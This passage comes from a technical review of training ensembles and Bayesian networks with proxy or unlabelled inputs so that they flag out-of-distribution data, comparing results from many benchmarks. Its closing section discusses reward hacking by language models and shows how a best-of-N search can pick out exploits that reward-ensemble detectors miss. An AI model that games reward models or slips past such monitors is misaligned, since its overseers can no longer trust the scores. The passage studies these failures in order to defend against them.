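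Noise contrastive priors use the same kind of proxy and worked well on flight delays, which seems to contradict this result. The inputs probably explain the difference. Slightly altering a flight's eight variables gives another plausible flight, with nothing to mark it as artificial, but adding noise to a photograph leaves a grain that a convolutional network can detect from a few pixels, whatever the photograph shows.

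Images from a generative adversarial network did little better. Training with Lee and colleagues' published code at its default settings raised the false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3% and hardly changed it for CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the same networks on real images then lowered the rate to 11.8% for CIFAR-10 and 49.0% for CIFAR-100.

Real data can also contain superficial cues that make outliers easy to detect. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues first processed the auxiliary sentences to resemble the training text more closely. Without that step, they suggest, the network may use these cues to identify which dataset a sentence came from. But moving all the outliers closer to the training data does not always help. When they gave difficult outliers more weight, the detector improved on the hardest test inputs but became slightly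 worse on noise.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images made almost no difference. Hendrycks and colleagues then exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured average precision, which summarises the fraction of flagged inputs that are truly outliers as the threshold loosens. It was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. When they used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, they saw hardly any improvement over the ordinary classifier.

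### Photographs in place of the widened Gaussian

Tiulpin and Blaschko compared real proxies with noise on that last pair of datasets. They trained greedy ensembles of 164-layer networks on CIFAR-100 and computed the disagreement term on CIFAR-10 photographs instead of samples from the widened Gaussian. The table gives the FPR95 followed by the AUC.

| OOD test set | Ordinary ensemble | Widened Gaussian | CIFAR-10 photographs |
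|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.81 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.45 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.89 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.49 / 0.86 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.53 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.83 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.55 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.78 |
| Average, four synthetic sets | 0.35 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.97 | 0.10 / 0.97 |

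Photographs worked better as proxy inputs than the widened Gaussian on textures, scenes and objects. FPR95 fell from 0.60 to 0.49 on Places365 and from 0.78 to 0.57 on textures. Most of that gain only reversed the harm done by the widened Gaussian. The ordinary ensemble already scored 0.52 on Places365 and 0.64 on textures, so photographs improved on it by just 0.03 and 0.07.

On house numbers, the AUC instead fell from 0.83 to 0.78, slightly below that of the ordinary ensemble. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and disagreement on those does not necessarily extend to flat patches of colour with a digit in the middle. Tiulpin and Blaschko call the relationship between proxies and detection "non-trivial", but they think unlabelled images can help if their classes do not overlap with the training classes.

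Photographs did as well on average as the widened Gaussian on synthetic images (bottom row), where the Gaussian had most of its success. They did better on blobs and slightly worse on uniform noise. An engineer who has suitable photographs therefore loses little by leaving out the Gaussian noise, at least for this network.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the proxies' source, because the weight λ of the disagreement term also differed, at 5 for the widened Gaussian and 1 for the photographs. Tiulpin and Blaschko chose each value by their usual in-distribution rule. A smaller λ makes sense for the photographs, since CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, and training the ensemble to disagree on those images can easily make it disagree on CIFAR-10's cars and trucks too. But a run with the widened Gaussian at λ = 1 would have shown how much of the difference came from the weight.

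CIFAR-10 also cannot be used as a test set once the ensemble has trained on it, which removes the nearest OOD set for CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, the closest remaining substitute, the AUC rose by only 0.01. Hendrycks and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 is too uniform to be a good source of outliers for CIFAR-100, so this run probably underestimates how well real proxies can work. A broader collection of images might have worked better.

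### Context points in Bayesian networks

Training Bayesian neural networks with a prior over functions penalises departures from a Gaussian process prior at chosen context points. Samples from such a network play a similar role to ensemble members, but the prior, rather than a reward for disagreement, sets how uncertain the network should be at those points.

Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, first had to fix the penalty. A network with finitely many weights, linearised around its current weights, can vary in only finitely many directions, whereas a typical Gaussian process varies in infinitely many, so the KL divergence between the two is infinite. Similarly, a distribution confined to a flat sheet has infinite divergence from a three-dimensional Gaussian. Their method, GFSVI, makes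 the divergence finite by adding a tiny constant to the variance in every direction, and estimates it at a sample of points.

With image data they used only 20 to 25 points per training step, from one of three sources:

- **Random.** Half the points are training images. The other half are uniform noise over a range that extends beyond the data's by half its width at each end.
- **Random pixel.** Each pixel takes a value that some training image in the batch has at the same position, so every pixel looks normal on its own but the image makes no sense.
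- **KMNIST.** These are real images of handwritten Japanese characters.

Each network was trained on MNIST digits or on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and the other dataset served as the OOD test. A single threshold on the entropy of the prediction classified each image as in-distribution or OOD, and the table gives the percentage classified correctly. FVI is an older method with a Gaussian process prior, and TFSVI derives its prior over functions from a prior over weights.

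| Training data | Method | Random | Random pixel | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | GFSVI | 85.3 | 86.7 | 99.7 |
| Clothing | FVI | 92.5 | 84.2 | 97.5 |
| Clothing | TFSVI | 80.2 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| Digits | GFSVI | 92.1 | 86.8 | 98.0 |
| Digits | FVI | 89.4 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| Digits | TFSVI | 88.7 | 86.1 | 89.3 |

These differences were not visible in ordinary accuracy. All nine clothing classifiers were between 90.0% and 91.0% accurate. Among the digit classifiers, only FVI's accuracy changed much, from 98.8% with random pixels to 94.3% with KMNIST. An engineer choosing context points by validation accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer one source to another.

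Calibration was more sensitive to the choice of points. KMNIST points improved GFSVI's detection of out-of-distribution inputs, but its calibration error on clothing was 4.2%, about twice the 2.0% it had with random points, and its log-likelihood was also worse.

The choice of points barely affected TFSVI. This may be because its prior, which comes from the weights, does not assign high uncertainty to unfamiliar images, so enforcing it at better points would change little.

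Cinquin and colleagues found the same pattern with FSP-Laplace. For networks trained on images of clothing, detection accuracy was 79.7% with random context points and 99.4% with KMNIST, while classification accuracy was 90.9% with both. An ordinary network with no prior over functions scored 79.4% on detection, so the random points added almost nothing. In this case, the KMNIST points did not worsen calibration.

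The clothing classifier's figures above 99% need some caution because its context points, KMNIST characters, closely resemble its test inputs, MNIST digits. Both are handwritten strokes on small grey-scale images. The reverse experiment, which tests a digit classifier on clothing, is fairer because Japanese characters look nothing like clothes. Real images still helped two of the methods there, but less than the clothing results suggest. GFSVI rose from 92.1% to 98.0% and FSP-Laplace from 89.5% to 97.7%, while FVI did not improve.

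### How repulsive last-layer ensembles choose their points

Steger and colleagues treat the choice of proxies as the main reason why earlier function-space methods had often done worse than plain deep ensembles. In their ensemble of output heads on one shared network, each head moves towards a good fit to the labels and away from the other heads, with a repulsion of

Σⱼ ∇k(fᵢ, fⱼ) / Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ), where k(fᵢ, fⱼ) = exp(−distance(fᵢ, fⱼ)/ν),

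and the distance compares the heads' predictions on the proxy inputs.

This expression is the gradient of log Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ), so it has almost the same form as the greedy term of Tiulpin and Blaschko. The difference is that the sum includes the head's own kernel, which always equals 1 and keeps the denominator from vanishing. With two heads, the repulsion is close to 1/(2ν) when they nearly coincide and less than a tenth of that once they are 3ν apart. Because the repulsion becomes weak once the heads clearly differ, the unlimited reward of the greedy version is gone.

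Steger and colleagues want the proxies to be diverse and to cover the parts of the input space that matter for the task. Earlier methods drew them from the training data or a smoothed version of it. Steger and colleagues object, as Abe and colleagues did, that this adds uncertainty where the networks should be confident. Such proxies also cannot teach the heads anything about features absent from the training data. Steger and colleagues also reject sampling at random from the whole input range, because hardly any of the samples are relevant in high dimensions.

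They therefore use natural images from another source. For a digit classifier they use eMNIST, which contains handwritten letters, and for CIFAR classifiers they use TinyImageNet. If no such data are available, they cut up training images and shuffle the patches, which keeps the colours and local textures but destroys the shapes that people use to recognise objects. They report that shuffled images work about as well as unlabelled OOD data.

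Shuffling has an advantage over noise because the proxies share most of their low-level statistics with the training data, so the heads cannot separate the two by grain or brightness. They could still learn to detect the straight seams between patches. Shuffling also relies on rearrangement destroying an image's label. It does for a photo of a dog, but not for a satellite image of forest or a microscope slide of uniform tissue. A shuffled copy of either has the same correct answer as the original, so disagreement on it would be a mistake.

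### Two explanations that coincide in training

The proxies so far have served to make the ensemble uncertain, but unlabelled data can also make its members learn different things. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia, and every sick patient in its records was scanned on a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner. The network can fit all the labels using either the lungs or the mark. The mark is easier to learn, so the members of an ordinary ensemble are likely to all rely on it. If they do, they will all confidently diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient scanned on the portable machine.

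The training data can't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same label on every example. Scans from another hospital, where healthy patients also go through the portable machine, can separate them even without labels, because a network that reads the lungs and a network that reads the mark give different answers on those scans.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a method called D-BAT. It trains the first model normally. The second model minimises its own training loss plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled OOD inputs. For two classes the penalty is

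−log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' class probabilities. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would pick different classes if each drew its answer at random. If both models give 99% to the same class, the penalty is 3.92. If they give 99% to opposite classes, it is 0.02. The first model has already learned the easy feature, so the second can lower the penalty by learning another feature that also fits the labels.

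In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several heads on a shared network at the same time. Their method, DivDis, penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. A head could reduce it to zero by always predicting the same class, so another term keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected proportion. A user then picks the best head using a few labels, for example on inputs where the heads disagree most.

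For uncertainty estimation, the second stage is optional. If one ensemble member relies on the lungs and another on the mark, they would disagree whenever the two features suggest different diagnoses. An ordinary ensemble would be confidently wrong on those patients. This disagreement is more informative than disagreement on noise because it comes from two real hypotheses about the task. But averaging the two members does not give a good diagnosis, so someone still has to find out which feature is right.

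### The mix of unlabelled data

The hospital example shows that the two penalties favour different unlabelled data. Let r be the share of unlabelled scans on which the mark still correctly indicates whether the disease is present, and let both classes be equally common. The first model predicts from the mark, and the second predicts correctly from the lungs. The table gives the second model's penalty, assuming 99% confidence for D-BAT and firm yes-or-no predictions for DivDis.

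| Share r where mark and disease go together | D-BAT penalty | DivDis penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.53 | 0.37 |

If the two features always conflict (r = 0), the lung model is ideal for D-BAT because it disagrees with the mark model on every scan, but it is the worst possible model for DivDis because each model's prediction determines the other's. If the features are unrelated (r = 0.5), the lung model is ideal for DivDis, while D-BAT penalises it on the half of the scans where both models are right. At r = 0.9, which is perhaps closest to what a second hospital would supply, neither penalty strongly favours the lung model.

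Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* and found this dependence in practice. Each method performs best on a particular distribution of unlabelled data, and its performance can drop significantly as the data moves away from that distribution. An engineer without labels cannot measure r directly, and so cannot easily tell which method suits the data.

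They also found that disagreement alone is not enough. The second model can satisfy D-BAT without using the lungs, for instance by detecting the other hospital's scanner and reversing the first model's answer on those images. The solution that training finds depends on what the network learns most easily, which in turn depends on its architecture and pretraining. In their experiments on photographs of birds against land or water and on pictures of household objects, using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best combination also changed with the unlabelled data. Training more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

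This fits the results of Scimeca and colleagues, in which most networks kept relying on the easy feature despite the reward for disagreement. A disagreement term can rule out one solution, but most of the many that remain are useless.

### Disagreement on hard training examples

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a separate OOD dataset. The method finds hard examples in the training data during training and encourages the members to disagree on those. It also avoids comparing every pair of members, which takes a lot of computation in large ensembles, since 50 members form 1,225 pairs. These changes made the method practical on ImageNet, where Rubinstein and colleagues report better generalisation to OOD data and better OOD detection than many existing scores.

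Abe and colleagues' objection to rewarding disagreement on training data is weaker here, because hard examples are by definition the ones an ensemble tends to get wrong. The usual cues may also conflict in a hard example, such as a cow on a beach, and it then serves the same purpose as an unlabelled scan from the second hospital.

However, the method can only use conflicts that occur in the training data. If the mark and the disease coincide in every scan, no example, however hard, can separate them. Some hard examples are also mislabelled or blurred, and members that disagree on them have not learned anything about unfamiliar inputs.

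### Unlabelled data from the place of use

Real proxies can assume away what makes OOD detection difficult, which is that nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. If the proxies come from nearly the same source as the test set, as KMNIST and MNIST arguably do for a clothing classifier, a high score shows that the model can recognise inputs very similar to the proxies it trained on, but is little evidence that it would detect a shift nobody anticipated. This problem is particularly relevant to D-BAT and DivDis, because experimenters often take the unlabelled data from the test distribution itself.

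Many users do have unlabelled data from the setting where they will use the model. A hospital that is about to install a diagnostic model has an archive of its own scans, and labelling them is the expensive part. Those scans are the most direct sample of the region that Cinquin and colleagues want context points to cover, so refusing to use them would make the problem needlessly hard.

Both positions seem right, but for different uses. If the aim is to adapt a model to a known new setting, training on unlabelled data from that setting is legitimate, and the test should use fresh data from the same setting. If the aim is a general warning for unexpected inputs, the test shifts must be of a different kind from the proxies. Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to this standard than most, because they kept the auxiliary and test sets disjoint and used one auxiliary collection against many test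 sets. Their results on emojis and noise show that some transfer is possible, but the weak results on CIFAR-100, both in their density model and in later experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, show that this transfer is limited.

Data from the place of use also bring a practical difficulty that separate datasets avoid: most of the inputs may be perfectly ordinary. Suppose a share π of the unlabelled inputs comes from the training distribution p(x), and the rest lie elsewhere. In the simple loss that rewards variance with weight γ, variance at a familiar input is multiplied by

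p(x) − γ · π · p(x) = p(x) · (1 − γπ).

If γ is larger than 1/π, this is negative, and training favours disagreement on ordinary inputs over fitting their labels. γ must stay below 2 when half the stream is familiar, and below about 1.1 when 90% is. Removing the most familiar inputs first would allow a larger weight, but requires a detector good enough to recognise them.

A user with unlabelled target data can also, for example, adapt the network's features to the new setting or label a few hundred examples. In the hospital example, a few dozen labelled scans on which the mark and the lungs conflict would show which feature is right. Disagreement within the ensemble cannot show this, but its best use may be in choosing which scans to label.

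## How well proxy training carries over to natural distribution shift

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants the model's ensemble to disagree on the scans that the ensemble would misdiagnose. Tests on noise and swapped datasets provide little evidence of whether it will, because those inputs have no correct label, while nearly every scan from a new hospital has one.

A convincing test would compare an ensemble trained on proxy inputs with an ordinary ensemble that uses the same total compute, on a natural shift not used to choose the proxies or the weight of the disagreement term. WILDS, a public collection of datasets with natural shifts, has suitable data, including tissue slides from several hospitals and satellite images from different years. One could train on slides from some of the hospitals, choose the weight on held-out slides from those same hospitals, and test on slides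 from a different hospital.

The test would also have to measure errors, since flagging every slide from the new hospital would be useless. If an ensemble gets 90% of them right, its members have to disagree more on the 10% it gets wrong.

No one appears to have published such a test of the widened Gaussian. Tiulpin and Blaschko used noise and swapped datasets in their main experiments. They ran only one test in which the labels kept their meaning, on artificially corrupted photographs, and the method made no significant difference there. The available evidence therefore comes from studies of related methods, and none of these studies meets all the conditions above.

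### The ordinary ensemble as a baseline

Ordinary ensembles do better than their members under shift, but so do larger networks. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues compared accuracy on shifted data with accuracy on the original test set for 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. The shifted data included CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet, and newly collected versions of both test sets. For single networks, the relationship was close to linear, so accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the shifted data.

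Ensembles of four networks lay on the same line as single networks. When Abe and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. They also found that ensembles had no advantage in NLL or calibration among models that did equally well on the original data.

In one comparison, an ensemble of four 18-layer networks performed almost exactly like a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of that dataset. They improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original data and 0.76 on the shifted data. A fair test of proxy training should therefore include a larger single network, although Abe and colleagues note that training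 one to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

A disagreement term could still help. Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference gave higher variance on OOD data, even after controlling for label noise. Ordinary ensembles did not, so they seem to lack some of the variance they should have.

But more disagreement can make the error rate harder to estimate. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement matches the error rate under most changes of style. Where it does, a hospital can estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled scans. Suppose two networks each misdiagnose 12% of scans and disagree on 12%. If a disagreement term raised their disagreement to 30% without reducing their errors, the networks would look much less accurate than they are.

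A plain ensemble's confidence falls as a shift grows, even if its members hardly disagree. Rubinstein and colleagues showed this in 2024 with five ImageNet classifiers that shared a pretrained network and differed only in their last two layers. They used the confidence of the average prediction to tell corrupted photographs from clean ones. The AUC rose from 0.619 for the mildest corruptions to 0.835 for the most severe, while a single network's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.5%.

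They also tried a score that depends only on disagreement. For each class it takes the highest probability that any member gives, then adds these up:

disagreement score = Σ over classes of ( highest probability given by any member ).

Five identical members score 1, however uncertain they are, and five members certain of five different classes score 5. Rubinstein and colleagues divide this score by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking. With this score, the plain ensemble's AUC was only 0.565 for mild corruptions and 0.625 for severe ones, so most of the warning signal came from the members' own uncertainty.

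### Training members to disagree on other images

The same experiments come closest to the test described above. Rubinstein and colleagues trained five-model ensembles with D-BAT and DivDis, two methods that reward members for giving different answers on unlabelled data. They used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, as the proxy data. They compared these ensembles with ordinary ones, with ones whose members were trained with different settings, and with ones trained by their own method, which rewards disagreement on hard training examples.

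The table gives the AUC for telling each test set from ordinary ImageNet photographs. iNaturalist and OpenImages contain classes that ImageNet lacks.

| Ensemble | Score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Varied training settings | Confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| D-BAT, renditions as proxies | Disagreement | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
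| DivDis, renditions as proxies | Disagreement | 0.600 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| Hard training examples | Disagreement | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

Training on the renditions helped most with unfamiliar classes, even though the renditions show familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Both methods detected severe corruptions better than the ordinary ensemble did, but they were worse at detecting mild ones. Varying the training settings, which requires no proxies, worked better on both levels of corruption and about as well on iNaturalist.

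The ensembles behind the two corruption figures in the bottom row classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, even though that row looks best. Each ensemble's five members chose five different classes for practically every image, clean or corrupted, and the detector worked because the disagreement score was still slightly higher on corrupted images. When the method was used to detect unfamiliar classes, its ensemble kept a classification accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary ensemble. Rubinstein and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best detector for each type of shift, so the method was tuned to the shifts it was tested on.

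An ensemble trained to disagree does not necessarily do well with every measure of disagreement. With mutual information, the hard-example method's AUC was between 0.503 and 0.586 on the four test sets, little better than chance, although Tiulpin and Blaschko got good results on noise with the same measure.

Using the unlabelled renditions hardly improved accuracy under shift. D-BAT scored 37.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, compared with 37.9% for a single network. On the renditions, it scored 45.2%, compared with 44.7% for the single network.

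An ensemble trained with DivDis classified 45.2% of the renditions correctly when its proxies came from ImageNet-A, but only 41.8% when it had trained to disagree on the renditions themselves. This is direct evidence for the objection that disagreement on inputs with a correct label can replace right answers with wrong ones. A hospital that used its own scans as proxies would run the same risk.

Training 50 members to disagree on hard training examples gave 50.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. In a similar run, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 83.7%, about two points below a single network. But the method's detection AUC on OpenImages fell from 0.941 with five members to 0.878 with 50, below that of the ordinary ensemble of five.

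The accuracy gain also depended on the network. When Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last layer of an 18-layer network, accuracy on every test set stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary ensemble's, but the AUCs rose by about 0.01. In their experiments, a gain in detection therefore did not reliably indicate a gain in accuracy. They did not report calibration.

### Training outliers that resemble the test data

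A strict benchmark for proxy training must keep the training outliers separate from the test data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 detection methods, some of which train on outliers. In the benchmark's first version, some outlier classes also appeared in the test sets, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 removes the overlap and provides separate data for tuning.

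The table gives the AUC on near and far OOD images for 18-layer networks. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. VOS uses an energy score, so the fairest comparison is with an ordinary network that uses the same score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, highest class probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
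| Ordinary, energy score | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 |
| VOS | 0.877 / 0.908 | 0.809 / 0.813 | 0.825 / 0.910 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.848 / 0.890 |

VOS made almost no difference except on far images for CIFAR-100, where it gained 0.015. Its large improvements in the original paper did not carry over to these networks and test sets.

Outlier exposure did much better, especially on near OOD images. Zhang and colleagues attribute its result on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. The outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes, and Tiny ImageNet consists of other ImageNet classes. If detection of Tiny ImageNet was nearly perfect, the average AUC of 0.883 across the two sets implies only about 0.77 on the other, CIFAR-10, which would be worse than the ordinary network's average.

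On far images, outlier exposure had a smaller advantage or none. Its AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.814, below the 0.857 of G-ODIN, a method that uses no outliers, and on ImageNet-200 it did worse than the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test data resemble them. Even when the outliers and test images have no classes in common, they can still share a source and a photographic style.

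Training on outliers can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Outlier exposure reduced it by less than one percentage point, but UDG, another method in the comparison, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on the full ImageNet because it is hard to find outliers that don't overlap with the test data. Diffusion models can now generate such outliers, but the 2025 BOOD and GOOD results described earlier cover only 100 ImageNet classes.

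### Detectors that flag familiar objects

Most of these scores measure how well a model detects new classes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the benchmark in which detectors should accept familiar objects even when they look different. This version adds corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected ImageNet test set to the in-distribution images.

Most detectors lost more than 0.10 in AUC on near OOD images. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier scored by its highest class probability, the AUC fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The best combination in the comparison, training on heavily altered copies of the training images and using a different score, reached 0.697. Zhang and colleagues count every flag on a familiar object as a mistake. That may be too strict, since the classifier labelled only 54% of the wider in-distribution set correctly, and a warning about a misclassified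 image is useful.

A different benchmark, BROAD, treats many such changes as shifts that a detector should catch. Its 12 test sets cover new classes, adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a classifier), generated images, severe corruptions and photographs that show two known classes at once. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2024), who introduced BROAD in *Expecting The Unexpected*, tested 17 scores, none of which they trained on OOD data. The table gives the AUC of two of these scores on a pretrained vision transformer, together with that of a combined detector.

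| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combination of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The ViM detector was among the best at recognising new classes but close to chance on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data in the network's features, worked well on corrupted images but ranked photographs with two known objects as more normal than ordinary photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors are reliable only on the kinds of unfamiliar input their designers anticipated. They left out methods trained on OOD examples, partly because such training raises the risk of overfitting to one kind of shift.

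Their combined detector fits a mixture of Gaussians to eight scores, using only ordinary images that the network classified correctly, and flags images with unusual combinations of scores. Its average AUC across the five kinds of shift was 0.844, compared with 0.776 for the best single score. With an older network, ResNet-50, the gain was smaller, from 0.719 to 0.739. An ensemble's disagreement could be added as another score, so that the inputs it misses would do less harm than if it were the only warning.

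Neither benchmark measures calibration, and neither includes scans from a new hospital or images from a new region. Of their test data, the newly collected ImageNet test set is the most similar to a natural shift.

### Molecules unlike the training data

In drug discovery, researchers deliberately use models outside their training data because they want molecules better than any they already know. One approach uses a diffusion model to generate molecules and a second network, the guidance model, to steer it towards high predicted quality. If the guidance model is overconfident about unfamiliar molecules, it steers the generator towards molecules whose quality it overestimates.

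Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design*, train the guidance model to be uncertain on unlabelled molecules. For a batch of these, they add the penalty

(f − m)ᵀ K⁻¹ (f − m),

where f contains the model's predictions and m the values it should return to when it lacks evidence. For the predicted mean, m is the average training label, and for the predicted variance it is a high value that the user chooses. The matrix K records how similar the molecules are, according to the features of a network with random weights.

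K makes the penalty depend on whether similar molecules get similar predictions. If two molecules have a similarity of 0.9, K has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The penalty is about 1.05 if both predictions lie 1 above m, but 20 if one lies 1 above and the other 1 below. The model can therefore depart from the average for a whole family of molecules, but the penalty is large if it treats close relatives differently. Disagreement rewards such as those in MOD and the greedy method have no comparable rule, since they treat each proxy separately or average over all of them.

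Klarner and colleagues split 250,000 molecules into a low-scoring training set and a high-scoring validation set, and used another 500,000 unlabelled molecules as proxies. The scores combined software estimates of how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein, how drug-like it is and how easily chemists could make it. Every guidance model generated 3,000 molecules for each of five proteins. Klarner and colleagues discarded those that resembled any training molecule or failed the other criteria, then compared the best 5% by estimated binding.

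The method consistently produced better molecules than ordinary training or an ensemble of independently trained networks. The ensemble was among the best on in-distribution tasks but did not keep that advantage on the new molecules. This is the most encouraging evidence for proxy training under a practical shift, although the method used a single network and so did not involve disagreement between ensemble members.

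The proxies, however, came from the same database as the labelled molecules and covered much of the region that the generator would explore. When Klarner and colleagues kept a random 1% of them, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared. Keeping the 10% most similar to the labelled data worked as well as using all of them. In a second task, designing molecules made of linked benzene rings, removing the most relevant proxies also eliminated much of the benefit.

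They also chose the method's settings using the high-scoring validation molecules, so the tuning relied on knowing the direction of the shift in advance. They measured success by software estimates of the generated molecules' quality, which do not show whether the model's uncertainty was well calibrated or could be used to flag its errors.

### Pretrained models and reward models

Large pretrained models are trained on a vast range of inputs, which may give them some of the benefits of training with proxies. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with two pretrained models of the same size and design: CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2 did better than the ordinary classifier on both near and far OOD images, even when the in-distribution set included familiar objects with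 a changed appearance. CLIP was clearly better only on far images. These 2023 results do not show whether a disagreement term would improve such models.

For language models, the most relevant ensembles consist of reward models, which score the responses of another model as it is trained. As training continues, that model may find responses that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. These responses are often unlike those the reward models learned from, so disagreement among several reward models might expose them.

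The evidence that proxy training carries over to natural distribution shift is mixed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which uses the standard deviation of several models' scores to detect unfamiliar responses, cites earlier work that found this effective. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving partly blamed the members' similarity, since all started from the same language model. The same 2026 paper also describes experiments in which a cautious combination of the members' scores substantially reduced the harm from over-optimising the reward.

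Recent reward ensembles still rely on ordinary sources of diversity. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three models trained on different resamples of the data. It reports that keeping a language model closer to its starting point during initial training, which should be the cautious choice, can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from new responses. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten small output heads, each with 2,048 adjustable weights, on one frozen language model with two billion parameters.

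A disagreement term would have the same limit here as in Steger and colleagues' frozen image classifier, which became worse at detecting photographs after training to disagree on noise. If a good response and a deceptive one produce the same 2,048 features, each head gives the two responses the same reward.

Reward hacking also differs from a shift to a new hospital because the detector affects which inputs are selected. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses exploit the reward model, and the ensemble flags 99% of those. If the system generates 1,000 responses and picks the unflagged one with the highest score, the chance that at least one exploit goes unflagged is about 10%. With 10,000 responses it is about 63%, and an unflagged exploit is likely to be picked because its score is high. A good average AUC is therefore not enough when the search selects for the detector's mistakes.

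Such a search can use uncertainty by ranking responses by reward − λ · uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this works if the uncertainty is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. The paper trains its uncertainty estimate only on grade-school maths problems, then applies it to harder maths and to unrelated reasoning tasks. A reward ensemble trained to disagree on proxy responses would need the same kind of test, along with a comparison to an ordinary ensemble that uses the same amount of compute.
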